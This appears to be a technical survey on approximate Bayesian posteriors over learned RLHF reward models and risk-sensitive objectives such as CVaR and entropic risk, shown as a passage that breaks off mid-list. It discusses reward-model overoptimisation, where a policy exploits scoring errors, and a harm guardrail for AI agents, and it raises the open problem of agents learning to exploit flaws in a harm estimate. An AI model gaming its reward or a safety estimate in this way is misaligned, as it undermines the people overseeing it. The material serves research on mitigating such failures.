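# Approximate Posteriors over Learned Reward Models and Risk-Sensitive Decisions

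## Learned reward models and uncertainty about them

A reward model is a learned function whose score for a response, or a stretch of behaviour, predicts how much people will prefer it. Developers train one when they want an AI system to pursue a goal that nobody can write down as a formula, such as giving a helpful answer. People compare pairs of outputs, and a neural network learns scores that agree with their choices. A second system, the policy, then learns to produce outputs with high scores. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

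The comparisons cover very little of what a policy can produce, so many scoring functions fit them about equally well but disagree elsewhere. A Bayesian would assign each of these functions a probability, and a cautious agent would choose actions that do well even under the unfavourable ones. Nobody can compute those probabilities exactly for a large network, so the agent has to use an approximation, and the quality of that approximation limits how useful its caution can be.

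### From comparisons to scores

The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. For a prompt x and two responses y₁ and y₂, it sets the probability that a rater picks y₁ to

P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here r is the reward function. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points gives 88%.

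A reward model for text is typically a pretrained language model with an added output layer that produces a single number. Training minimises the average of −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)) over the dataset, where y⁺ is the response the rater chose and y⁻ is the one they rejected. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods for reward models, uses this standard loss throughout. For control agents, raters compare clips of behaviour, and a clip's score is the sum of the rewards at its steps.

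The simplest way to use the scores is best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses from the policy and keeps the one with the highest score. Researchers measure how far this shifts the distribution of outputs by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they separate. For best-of-n, the divergence from the original policy is at most log n − (n − 1)/n. This bound is about 1.8 nats (units of natural logarithm) for n = 16 and about 10 for n = 60,000.

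Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. The standard objective is

maximise over π: E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where π is the policy in training, π_ref is the policy before training, and β is the price of each nat of drift. As Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, recall, the optimum has a closed form: π*(y | x) is proportional to π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). With β = 0.1, one extra point of score multiplies a response's relative odds by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. A point that the reward model awards by mistake has exactly the same effect as a deserved one.

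Developers now use learned rewards alongside other signals, and can do without them where a program can grade the answer. For tasks that are harder to verify, Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discretizing Reward Models*, describe two standard options, a trained reward model or a language model prompted to act as judge. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) lists policy optimisation, reranking, filtering and automated evaluation among the current uses of reward models. Learned scores can also supplement a pass-or-fail outcome, as in *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026), which trains software agents partly on Bradley-Terry scores fitted to the policy's own comparisons of its attempts.

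The top reward models agree with annotated preferences 94% of the time on RewardBench and 84% on its successor, but Viswanathan and colleagues doubt that reward modelling is as close to finished as these results suggest. They asked for a winner at Wimbledon 2019 and scored several names with a leading reward model. The model gave one correct name −1.3 and another −19.3, which was lower than the −18.8 it gave a player who had not won.

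### Overoptimisation and the gold reward model

Under enough optimisation pressure, the reward model's mistakes start to dominate, and the learned reward keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls. Researchers call this overoptimisation. Measuring it requires knowing the true quality at many levels of pressure, and collecting that many human labels is too expensive.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided the cost by replacing people with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, the gold reward model, whose scores they treated as ground truth. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. The researchers held back a tenth of these, trained smaller reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest, optimised policies against the smaller models, and scored the results with the gold one. They found that gold reward followed d(a −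 b·d) for best-of-n and d(a − b·log d) for reinforcement learning, where d is the square root of the KL divergence and a and b are fitted to each setting. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and then falls. They had proposed the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

If the learned reward were the true reward plus independent Gaussian noise, choosing higher scores would still raise true reward, only more slowly. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute most of the decline in true reward to outputs leaving the range of the training data, where the learned score and true quality diverge. In their example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may learn that longer is better at any length. This diagnosis is also the main reason to hope that uncertainty estimates can help, because a good estimate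 could flag errors that are concentrated on unfamiliar outputs.

The design became the standard one. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, repeated it with open models and mislabelled 25% of the pairs, because human raters typically agree with each other only 60 to 75% of the time. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, scaled it up to a gold model of 70 billion parameters, reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, to find the most true reward that a given number of comparisons, M, can support. The peak gain grew roughly in line with √(log M), which rises only 1.4-fold over that 500-fold increase in data. For their smallest reward model, a plain log M fitted almost as well (R² of 0.990 against 0.992), so the slow growth is better established than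 the exact curve, and under either curve collecting more labels is a weak remedy for overoptimisation.

However, a gold reward model stands in for raters' labels, which can differ from what people actually want. Raters sometimes choose an answer that only looks right, and Gao and colleagues say that their setting excludes this source of overoptimisation.

### Many reward functions, one dataset

Suppose that in the length example, the longer answer in every labelled pair was also the more accurate one. A function that scores length and a function that scores accuracy would then fit the data equally well, but the first would score a long, wrong answer high and the second would score it low. More pairs of the same sort would not distinguish between the two functions.

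Real datasets are small enough to leave this kind of uncertainty. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) estimates that even well-funded projects collect at most hundreds of thousands of judgments. Machine-assisted curation can produce far more, and the Skywork-Reward-V2 models learned from about 26 million pairs. Even that is tiny compared with the space of possible prompts and answers.

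Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) showed in *Helping or Herding?* how much reward models trained on the same data can differ. For each task and model size, they trained 25 reward models, combining five pretraining seeds with five fine-tuning seeds. The 25 had similar accuracy on held-out pairs. At the largest size, accuracy on Reddit summaries was 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Yet two models from different pretraining seeds ranked different outputs first among 16 candidates more than half the time. Some of those disagreements must be near-ties. It is more telling that models from other pretraining seeds scored the chosen outputs well below the score from the model that chose them, and that this gap did not disappear with larger models.

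Bayes' rule turns this freedom into probabilities. With D for the feedback data, the posterior over rewards is

p(r | D) ∝ p(r) · ∏ᵢ σ(r(xᵢ, yᵢ⁺) − r(xᵢ, yᵢ⁻)).

The prior p(r) expresses how plausible each reward function was before any feedback, and the product is the Bradley-Terry probability of all the choices the raters made. Suppose there are only two candidates, initially equally plausible. Function A scores one kind of answer two points higher than another, and function B scores them equally. If a rater picks the answer that A favours, the posterior probability of A rises from 50% to 64%, and after five such choices it is 94%. But if A and B agree on every pair that raters saw and differ only on a kind of answer nobody compared, the probability stays at 50% however many choices the raters make.

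In small problems, researchers can carry this out almost literally. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) assumes that a person's reward is a weighted mix of a few known qualities, places a prior on the weights, and samples from the posterior by Markov chain Monte Carlo. This is infeasible for a neural network with billions of parameters, so researchers use substitutes for the posterior, such as ensembles (groups of separately trained reward models).

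### Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty

Ten raters compare two answers and split 5 to 5, while a second pair involves a type of response that nobody has ever rated. For both pairs, the best prediction is a 50% chance that the next rater will prefer a given answer. Raters disagree about the first pair, and they would still disagree if there were a thousand of them, so the uncertainty is aleatoric. The uncertainty about the second pair is epistemic, because it comes from a lack of data and more ratings would reduce it.

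The posterior distinguishes a pair of answers on which raters split evenly from a pair nobody has rated. If the prior for the score gap between two answers is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 2, a 5-to-5 split leaves the posterior centred on zero but reduces its standard deviation to about 0.6. A 500-to-500 split would reduce it to about 0.06. For the unrated pair it is still 2, so a reward function one standard deviation above the mean predicts that 88% of raters will choose the first answer, and one that is one standard deviation below predicts 12%.

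The total variance of a rater's choice is the sum of an epistemic part and an aleatoric part. The epistemic part is the variance of the predicted probability across plausible reward functions. The aleatoric part is the average variance that remains once the reward function is known. In the example, the epistemic part is about 8% of the total for the pair that ten raters saw and about 39% for the pair nobody saw. A cautious agent ought to take that difference into account, but a single predicted probability of 50% does not show it.

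In the standard model, all the aleatoric uncertainty is in the choice. The reward is a fixed but unknown number, so any uncertainty about it is epistemic, as *RewardUQ* points out. Some researchers instead treat the reward as random, with a mean and a variance that the network learns for each response. Comparisons alone cannot determine both, because multiplying all the means and standard deviations by the same positive number leaves every predicted choice unchanged, as *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) proves. To address this, the paper adds a second kind of label, which records whether a single response is above a fixed quality threshold.

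### The free constant

The Bradley-Terry formula contains only score gaps within a prompt, so adding a constant C(x) to every score for prompt x changes no prediction and no training loss. No number of comparisons can therefore determine this constant. Under the general test in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022), such ambiguity is harmless if every reward function compatible with the data leads to the same result in the intended use. With a single reward model, the constant is harmless for best-of-n because it doesn't change the order of the candidates. It is also harmless for the KL objective, where it multiplies the weight of every response to a prompt by the same factor, which cancels when the weights are normalized.

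An ensemble of separately trained reward models, whose scores serve as samples of plausible rewards, does not pass this test. In the invented example below, two ensemble members disagree symmetrically about two answers, and member B's scores include an arbitrary constant of 10.

| | Answer 1, raw | Answer 2, raw | Answer 1, centred | Answer 2, centred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member A | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
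| Member B | 10 | 11 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Lowest score | 1 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Variance | 20.25 | 30.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

With raw scores, the minimum is just member A's score, so member B has no effect. A variance penalty also favours answer 1, but only because of the constant. Subtracting each member's average score for the prompt restores the tie.

Eisenstein and colleagues deal with this during training by adding a small penalty on (r(x, y⁺) + r(x, y⁻))², which pulls each pair's mean score towards zero. *RewardUQ* adopts the same term and warns that practitioners often overlook it, which inflates standard deviations. Gao and colleagues also recentred their reward models, but with one constant per model, so that the initial policy's average score was zero. That is enough for plotting average curves but would not be enough for taking a minimum across ensemble members.

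Centring can make selection worse when it compares responses to different prompts. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, pooled responses to many prompts, kept the top-scoring 30%, and checked their human ratings. Subtracting each prompt's average score, estimated from separate reference responses, lowered the helpfulness of the selected responses for all six of their main reward models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4. The largest drop came from a model trained only on pairs. So the per-prompt constants in trained reward models do carry some information about quality, even though the loss does not require it. Centring remains the right step for comparing ensemble members on the same prompt, as a cautious objective does.

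### Approximation error and model error

A posterior used in practice can be wrong in two ways. Approximation error is the difference between the approximate posterior and the exact posterior of the same model. For instance, five ensemble members may be too few to reveal a bad tail, or they may all lie in the same region of plausible functions. More computation or a better algorithm would reduce this error. Model error comes from flaws in the model's prior, likelihood or features, and exact inference would not remove it.

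The Bradley-Terry likelihood is one source of model error. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) recounts that statisticians have shown maximum likelihood recovers the true scores when the data follow the Bradley-Terry formula. Raters' actual preferences may not follow it. If half the raters firmly prefer one answer and half firmly prefer the other, a model with one shared reward assigns both answers the same reward. As more raters are added, the posterior narrows around equal rewards, even though no rater considers the answers equally good.

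The two errors can also arise in the features, where the boundary between them depends on what counts as part of the model. Eisenstein and colleagues object that uncertainty sets derived from the finite sample of preferences leave out uncertainty about the representations learned in pretraining. If the model takes one pretrained network as given, even its exact posterior would not capture the disagreement they found between pretraining seeds. If the model includes a prior over pretrained networks, that disagreement is ordinary epistemic uncertainty, which an ensemble approximates badly when its members share one pretrained network.

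Hahami and colleagues remark that a pessimistic reward, a score lowered where uncertainty is high, is only as informative as the posterior behind it. Anyone relying on such a reward needs to know whether the posterior that people can compute in practice is good enough, especially on the unfamiliar outputs that optimisation favours. They also need to know whether the posterior's faults become worse under an objective that uses only the bad tail, such as conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average over the worst few per cent of plausible rewards.

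## Risk measures and what they ask of a posterior

A risk measure turns a distribution of possible rewards into one number, which the agent maximises. For a single response, the distribution consists of the scores that plausible reward functions give it, weighted by each function's posterior probability. Some risk measures depend only on the centre of this distribution and others only on its worst few per cent, so an approximate posterior can be accurate enough for one measure but not for another.

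An invented example shows the differences. Ten equally weighted ensemble members score two responses, and each member's scores are already centred for the prompt. Response A gets 2 from eight members and −3 from the other two. Response B gets 0.8 from all ten.

### The common measures

Let R be the uncertain reward of a response, μ its posterior mean and σ its standard deviation. The simplest risk measure is μ, which depends only on the centre of the posterior. A's mean of 1.0 is higher than B's, so this measure ranks A above B.

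Two popular rules subtract a penalty for spread from the mean, giving μ − kσ or μ − λσ², where k and λ set the strength of the penalty. Both need the posterior's mean and spread. A's standard deviation is 2 and its variance is 4, while B has no spread, so A scores below B once k exceeds 0.1 or λ exceeds 0.05. If every reward doubles, the first penalty doubles but the second quadruples, so a λ tuned for one reward model may be wrong for another with a wider range of scores. Both rules also penalise spread above the mean. Suppose nine members score a response 0 and the tenth scores it 10. Its mean is 1 and its standard deviation is 3, so with k = 1 it gets −2. It therefore ranks below a response that all ten members score 0, even though no member considers it worse.

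Value at risk (VaR) at tail level α is the quantile that the reward R falls below with probability α. Only that point of the distribution has to be right, because how low the rewards go beyond it doesn't affect VaR. A's VaR is −3 at a tail level of 10% and 2 at 25%, and the 25% figure would still be 2 if the two dissenting members had scored A at −300. Finding the policy with the best VaR under uncertain rewards is also NP-hard, as Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020) note in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*.

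CVaR averages over the entire worst fraction α. For a continuous distribution, it is the expected reward given that R is at or below its VaR. That definition fails for an ensemble. At α = 30%, A's VaR is 2 and no score is higher, so the conditional average is the ordinary mean, 1.0, but the worst three of the ten members average (−3 − 3 + 2)/3, or about −1.33.

Rockafellar and Uryasev, in *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk*, found a formula that avoids the problem. They wrote it for the losses of an investment portfolio. For rewards it becomes

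CVaR_α(R) = max over s of { s − (1/α) · E[max(0, s − R)] }.

Here s is a trial threshold, and the expectation is the average shortfall below it. For A at α = 30%, the best threshold is 2. Two members in ten fall short of it by 5, so the average shortfall is 1 and the result is 2 − 1/0.3, or −1.33. At α = 20%, every threshold between −3 and 2 gives −3, so B wins by 0.8 to −3. In fact B wins at every tail level below 83%. Rockafellar and Uryasev (2002), in *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, treat the discrete case, which matters wherever a model rests on a finite set of samples. Brown and colleagues use the formula to find the best policy for a set of sampled reward functions by linear programming, in polynomial time. (Their α is the complement of the one here, so their 0.95 is a 5% tail.)

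CVaR depends on the shape of the tail, which the mean and standard deviation do not determine. If the posterior is normal, CVaR at 5% is μ − 2.06σ. If the posterior has the same mean and standard deviation but puts 5% of the probability at a single point far below the mean and the other 95% at a point just above the mean, CVaR at 5% is μ − 4.36σ.

The minimum over members uses only the lowest value, so it depends on the number of members as well as on the posterior. For a normal posterior, the lowest of five samples is on average 1.2 standard deviations below the mean, and the lowest of a hundred is 2.5 below. With K equally weighted members, CVaR at any tail level up to 1/K equals the minimum, so an ensemble of five gives the same CVaR at 5%, 10% and 20%.

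Entropic risk is −β log E[exp(−R/β)]. It uses the whole distribution but gives exponentially more weight to low rewards, and a smaller β makes it more risk-averse. The table lists A's value under each measure. B's value is 0.8 under every measure because its reward is certain.

| Measure | What it needs from the posterior | Value of A |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | Centre | 1.0 |
| μ − kσ, with k = 1 | Centre and spread | −1.0 |
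| μ − λσ², with λ = 2 | Centre and spread | −7.0 |
| VaR at 10% | One quantile | −3.0 |
| CVaR at 20% | Shape of the bad tail | −3.0 |
| Minimum | Extreme point | −3.0 |
| Entropic, with β = 0.25 | Whole distribution, mostly the bad tail | −2.6 |

Theorists in finance have proposed four axioms for a sensible, or "coherent", risk measure. *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods* (Singh, Lacotte and colleagues, 2017) states them for costs. For rewards, they are: (1) a response that is at least as good as another under every hypothesis must get at least as high a value; (2) adding a constant to the reward adds the same constant to the value; (3) multiplying the reward by a positive factor multiplies the value by the same factor; and (4) the value of two uncertain rewards combined is at least the sum of their separate values. The mean, the minimum and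 CVaR satisfy all four. The spread penalties fail the first, as the good-surprise example showed, and entropic risk fails the third.

Every coherent risk measure also equals the lowest expected reward an adversary can produce by changing the probabilities within fixed limits. For CVaR, the adversary may multiply the probability of any hypothesis by at most 1/α. At α = 20%, the adversary can raise the combined probability of the two members that score A low from 20% to 100%.

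### The entropic reward and its special cases

Entropic risk also has an adversary, who pays a price for changing the probabilities instead of facing a fixed limit. Hahami and colleagues use this idea to derive one formula that covers several rules from practice. Let p be the posterior distribution of a response's reward. The adversary chooses another distribution Q to make the expected reward low, but pays β for every nat by which Q diverges from p. The effective reward is

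r̃ = min over Q of { E_Q[r] + β · KL(Q ‖ p) }.

To solve this, let C = E_p[exp(−r/β)] and define the tilted distribution Q*(r) = p(r) · exp(−r/β)/C, which shifts probability towards low rewards. Substituting p in terms of Q* gives

β · KL(Q ‖ p) = β · KL(Q ‖ Q*) − E_Q[r] − β log C.

When the expected reward E_Q[r] is added, it cancels, which leaves β · KL(Q ‖ Q*) − β log C. Only the first term depends on Q, and it is zero when Q = Q*. So the adversary chooses the tilted distribution, and

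r̃ = −β log E_p[exp(−r/β)].

A series expansion shows what the formula takes from the posterior:

r̃ = μ − σ²/(2β) + κ₃/(6β²) − …

Here κ₃ is the third central moment, which is negative when the bad tail is longer. As β grows, every term after the first vanishes and r̃ approaches the mean, because the penalty for changing the posterior becomes too large for the adversary to change anything. As β shrinks towards zero, the adversary can move all the probability to the worst case, and r̃ approaches the minimum. If the posterior is normal, κ₃ and all later terms are zero, so r̃ is exactly μ − σ²/(2β), a variance penalty with λ = 1/(2β). The mean, the minimum and the variance penalty are the three ways of combining ensemble scores that Coste and colleagues tested.

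A's scores are far from normal, and for them the variance formula and the exact value come apart:

| β | Exact entropic value of A | Variance formula |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| 1 | −1.42 | −1.00 |
| 0.5 | −2.20 | −3.00 |
| 0.25 | −2.60 | −7.00 |

Hahami and colleagues make the same comparison for a ten-member ensemble split eight to two, and point out that the variance formula becomes too pessimistic at small β. At β = 0.25 it gives A a value below every member's score, which no reweighting of the members could produce. At β = 1 the formula is instead less cautious than the exact value, because it leaves out the skew.

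The β in the adversary's penalty need not equal the β that keeps the policy near its starting point. Hahami and colleagues set them equal for simplicity, so developers don't have to tune λ. But this choice has large effects. At β = 0.1, λ would be 5 and A's penalised score would be −19.

Hahami and colleagues also estimate how accurate these terms are when computed from a small ensemble. The relative error of the estimated variance is about √(2/(K − 1)) for K members, which is 71% for five and 47% for ten. Reducing it to 10% would take 201 members. These figures assume a normal distribution, and heavy tails would increase the error. Higher terms of the series are even harder to estimate, so they recommend the variance formula as the default for small ensembles. Averaging exp(−r/β) directly over the members gives a result that is too high on average, and at small β a single low score dominates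 the average.

The recommendation is reasonable if the posterior is roughly normal. If it has a separate bad mode, as A's does, five members may miss that mode. When each member independently has a 20% chance of giving the low score, all five give the high one 33% of the time, and then every measure in the first table except a perfectly informed one returns 2. For heavy-tailed posteriors, Hahami and colleagues suggest CVaR instead, which does not need the exponential average to be finite. However, Deo and Murthy (2023) explain in *Importance Sampling for Minimization of Tail Risks* that the number of samples needed to optimise CVaR grows in proportion to 1/α.

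### Risk for one response and risk for a whole policy

So far the risk measure has applied to one response at a time. It can also apply to a policy's expected reward over all prompts. With ρ for the risk measure, the two objectives are

response level: E over (x, y) of ρ(r(x, y)), and policy level: ρ(E over (x, y) of r(x, y)),

where ρ acts on the uncertainty about r. For the mean they are identical. For the minimum and CVaR, the response-level value can never be higher than the policy-level value, and it can be lower, because errors on different prompts may cancel.

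Suppose there are two equally likely reward functions and three possible responses to each of two prompts:

| | Reward function 1 | Reward function 2 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response a | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Response b | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Response c | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

An agent that takes the worst case response by response chooses c for both prompts and gets a total of 1.8. An agent that takes the worst case over the whole policy chooses a for one prompt and b for the other, which gives a total of 2 under either reward function.

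To find it, the agent has to know that a is good exactly when b is bad. The separate distributions of a and b, each an even chance of 0 or 2, do not contain that information. They would be the same if both responses were good under the same reward function, but the total would then be 4 or 0 instead of always 2. A policy-level measure therefore requires joint samples, each of which is one reward function applied to every prompt. Ensemble members and Markov chain Monte Carlo samples have this form, but a list of means and variances for the individual responses does not.

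Research on prediction makes the same distinction. *From Predictions to Decisions* (Wen, Osband and colleagues, 2021) shows that good decisions in a broad class of problems require accurate joint predictions, not just accurate predictions for each input separately. *The Neural Testbed* (2021) illustrates the difference with two coins, one fair and the other either two-headed or two-tailed. Both have a 50% chance of heads on the first toss, but the chance of two heads in a row is 25% for the fair coin and 50% for the other. *Epistemic Neural Networks* (2021) observes that joint predictions can also separate genuine ambiguity from a lack of data, which single predictions cannot do.

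*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) applies caution at the policy level. The reward is linear in known features, r = θ · φ(x, y), and comparisons determine θ only up to a region of plausible values. The paper scores each policy by the lowest expected reward that any single θ in the region gives it. This score equals the policy's estimated reward minus a multiple of the uncertainty in that estimate, so it is a "centre minus spread" rule.

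They also subtract a reference vector from the features, for a reason related to the free constant in the Bradley-Terry model. Suppose two responses have features (1, 1) and (1, 0). They share the first feature, so comparing them gives information only about the second weight. The uncertainty about the first response's reward can therefore be arbitrarily large, even though the uncertainty about its advantage over the second response is small. Without a reference, the penalty would mostly reflect a quantity that comparisons cannot determine.

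Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, apply the idea to language models with AdvPO. The features are the last-layer activations of the reward model, and the adversary must choose one set of output weights for all responses. They prove that this is less conservative than penalising each response separately. This follows because the policy-level penalty is the length of an average vector, which cannot exceed the average of the vectors' lengths.

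In an experiment on summaries of Reddit posts, judges preferred AdvPO's output in 67% of comparisons and the output of a response-level penalty with the same uncertainty estimate in 30%. On a dialogue dataset, the figures were 36% and 24.5%. The remaining comparisons on both datasets were ties. But AdvPO also used good reference responses, which the response-level method lacked. These may account for much of its lead, since AdvPO beat a version of itself without references by 74% to 17% on summaries.

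People also don't always want a lower policy-level risk. If the two prompts in the example come from different users, choosing a and b guarantees that one user gets a response worth 0, while choosing c gives both users 0.9. The policy-level measure lets one user's gain offset another's loss, and whether that is acceptable is an ethical question that we can't answer from the posterior.

### Other kinds of risk

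Papers on risk-sensitive AI often apply the same formulas to a different source of uncertainty, the variation in a policy's outputs from one sample to the next. This variation would exist even if the reward function were known exactly, and an agent could be cautious about it.

Eriksson and Dimitrakakis (2019), in *Epistemic Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, give an objective for each of the two kinds of caution. Let h be a hypothesis about the environment, including its rewards, and let U be a concave function, so that losses count for more than equal gains. An agent that is cautious about random outcomes maximises the average over h of E[U(R) | h], while one that is cautious about which hypothesis is true maximises the average over h of U(E[R | h]).

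Suppose two hypotheses are equally likely, and policy X always earns 2 under one hypothesis and 0 under the other. Policy Y has an equal chance of earning 2 or 0 under each hypothesis. X and Y are equally good by the first objective, because both have an even chance of earning 2 or 0 overall. Y is better by the second objective, because its expected reward is 1 whichever hypothesis is true, so only X exposes the agent to an error in its reward model.

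Most work on CVaR for language models concerns random outcomes. *Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) optimises a risk measure of the generated text, on the grounds that good outputs can offset toxic ones in an average. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) trains a single policy over many tail levels, so that users can choose α when they run the model. These methods make rare, low-scoring outputs rarer. If the reward model wrongly gives a harmful output a high score, that output does not fall in the tail.

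People who give demonstrations may be cautious too. Singh and colleagues modelled drivers whose attitudes to risk could range from neutral to concerned only with the worst case, and inferred each driver's cost function and attitude to risk. They tested the method on ten people in a driving simulator, who had to follow an erratic car closely without hitting it. A minute of data from each person was enough to reproduce driving styles from very cautious to risk-neutral. An agent that copied a driver's inferred caution would still have no protection against mistakes in the inference. To provide that protection, Brown and colleagues optimise against uncertainty about the demonstrator's reward function rather than match the demonstrator's attitude to risk, so the resulting policy can be safer than the demonstrations.

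### The case for caution

Zhu and colleagues give a formal argument for pessimism. They construct a choice among four actions in which a policy that maximizes the maximum-likelihood reward estimate falls short of the best policy by at least 0.1 on average, however many comparisons are used to fit the estimate. The shortfall of their pessimistic policy shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons. Pessimism helps because it discounts actions that the data rarely cover, whose estimated rewards may be high by chance. The guarantee holds only if the data cover the best policy well. A pessimistic agent will avoid even the best response if nobody has compared responses of that kind.

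The argument is stronger where a mistake would be catastrophic. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, propose a guardrail that blocks an action when a cautious but plausible theory predicts too much harm. They compare the candidate theories to a committee in which one unknown member is right. A plain average can outvote that member, while always deferring to the most alarmed member could mean following a very implausible theory. Their rule chooses the theory that maximises

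P(theory | data) × P(harm | action, theory),

and uses that theory's harm probability as the estimate. Suppose a theory with posterior probability 80% predicts a 1% chance of harm and one with probability 20% predicts 50%. The average is 10.8%. The products are 0.008 and 0.1, so the rule selects the second theory and reports 50%. A guardrail with a threshold of 20% would allow the action under the average and block it under the rule.

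With enough independent data from a fixed source, the reported probability of harm is provably never below the true one. If the true theory has a positive prior probability and the set of theories is countable, the true theory eventually becomes the most probable. Any other theory with a higher product of posterior probability and probability of harm must then assign harm a higher probability than the true theory does, so using it overstates the danger.

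An agent's own actions change the data it sees, so the data no longer come from a fixed source, as previously assumed. One method for this case is to rank the theories by posterior probability and keep each theory that holds at least a fraction γ of the combined probability of itself and all those ranked above it. The estimate is the highest probability of harm under any theory kept. If γ is less than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the estimate is at least the true harm probability at every step.

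Their experiment used a game with ten actions and 1,024 equally likely reward functions, in which any reward above a threshold sets off an explosion. A 90% guarantee requires γ to be below about 0.0001, but at small values of γ, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. At intermediate values, it did about as well as a guardrail that used the posterior average, sometimes with more explosions and less reward and sometimes the opposite. The cautious rule therefore had no clear advantage over the average when the posterior covered a small, known set of hypotheses.

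Later proposals build on the same idea. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) presents conservative action under Bayesian uncertainty as a remedy for Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop being a good one when people or machines optimise it. It adds that this requires advances in efficient Bayesian machine learning. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) proposes withholding a prediction when issuing it would raise the log-odds of harm by at least a set threshold compared with abstaining. It says designers should choose this threshold conservatively to allow for estimation error.

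### The expected-utility objection

A Bayesian can object to using a risk measure at all. In standard decision theory, the best action is the one with the lowest expected loss under the posterior (*One if by Land, Two if by Sea*, 2026). *Bayesian Prediction for Artificial Intelligence* (2013) likewise uses inference to obtain the probabilities and then a suitable utility function to determine the choice. If the reward is the utility, the agent should maximise its posterior mean. The usual RLHF objective is linear in the reward, so averaging it over the posterior replaces r with μ. Choosing B over A then lowers expected reward by 0.2 with no compensating gain in utility.

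An exact Bayesian also does not need pessimism to avoid being misled by estimates that are high by chance. The posterior mean of a response's reward is its expected reward given the data, even if the response was picked for having the highest mean. Zhu and colleagues' theorem is about a different agent, which relies on a single maximum-likelihood estimate.

One reply is that a reward model's score is not a utility. Bradley-Terry scores only predict raters' choices, and a very low score may correspond to an outcome much worse than its distance from zero suggests. If the true utility is a concave function of the score, maximizing expected utility already favors caution. Entropic risk fits this reply exactly, because it ranks responses by the expected value of the utility −exp(−r/β). CVaR does not fit, because no single utility function reproduces its ranking. For a fixed threshold s, the expression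 inside Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula is an expected utility, but the best threshold differs between responses.

Hahami and colleagues treat reward as the logarithm of the probability that a response is "optimal" and average that probability over the posterior. The effective reward is then +β log E[exp(r/β)], which is above the mean, so uncertainty makes a response more attractive. They call this the Bayesian-optimal use of an uncertain reward model under that assumption, when robustness is not a concern. The result depends on the set-up, since averaging the RLHF objective itself gives the mean instead.

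Another reply appeals to how people choose. Singh and colleagues recount the Ellsberg paradox, in which people win $10 if they draw a red ball from whichever of two urns they choose. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and the other holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Most people choose the known urn, and they choose it again when black is the winning colour. No single probability of drawing red from the unknown urn makes the known urn the better bet both times. Singh and colleagues use such findings to argue for richer models of human behaviour. The findings are good evidence about how people behave, but they do not show that an agent acting for people should share their aversion to unknown odds.

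For learned rewards, the most important reply is that nobody has the exact posterior. The mean an agent computes is an estimate, and searching for the response with the highest estimate favours responses whose reward is overestimated. Caution could offset this, provided the approximate posterior is wide where the estimates are wrong. Bengio and colleagues list the effect of approximation error among their open problems and ask how to stop an agent from learning to exploit flaws in the harm estimate.

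## Ensembles, dropout, Laplace and MCMC as approximations to a posterior

The main methods for approximating the posterior over a neural reward model are ensembles, dropout, the Laplace approximation and Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC). Given the same feedback, they can produce distributions with very different tails. The differences are easiest to see in a problem where the exact posterior can be computed.

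### A posterior small enough to compute

Suppose five raters compare two responses and all five prefer response 1. The only unknown is response 1's lead θ, the gap between the two scores. If the prior for θ is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 2, the posterior is

p(θ | five agreeing choices) ∝ σ(θ)⁵ · exp(−θ²/8).

Evaluating the right-hand side at closely spaced values of θ and dividing by the total gives the exact distribution. It peaks at 2.13 and has a mean of 2.45 and a standard deviation of 1.24. The lead has a 5% chance of being below 0.59 and a 5% chance of being above 4.65.

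The longer tail is on the high side. Five agreeing votes have a probability of only 0.14% if the lead is −1, so they nearly rule out that value. But the votes have a probability of 91% if the lead is 4 and 99% if it is 6, so only the prior makes 6 less plausible than 4.

This brute-force method fails quickly as parameters are added. With 100 values per parameter, ten parameters would already need 10²⁰ evaluations.

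### Ensembles

An ensemble replaces the posterior with a handful of trained models:

1. Choose K random seeds, which set the initial values of the new weights and the order of the data.
2. Train one reward model per seed on the Bradley-Terry loss.
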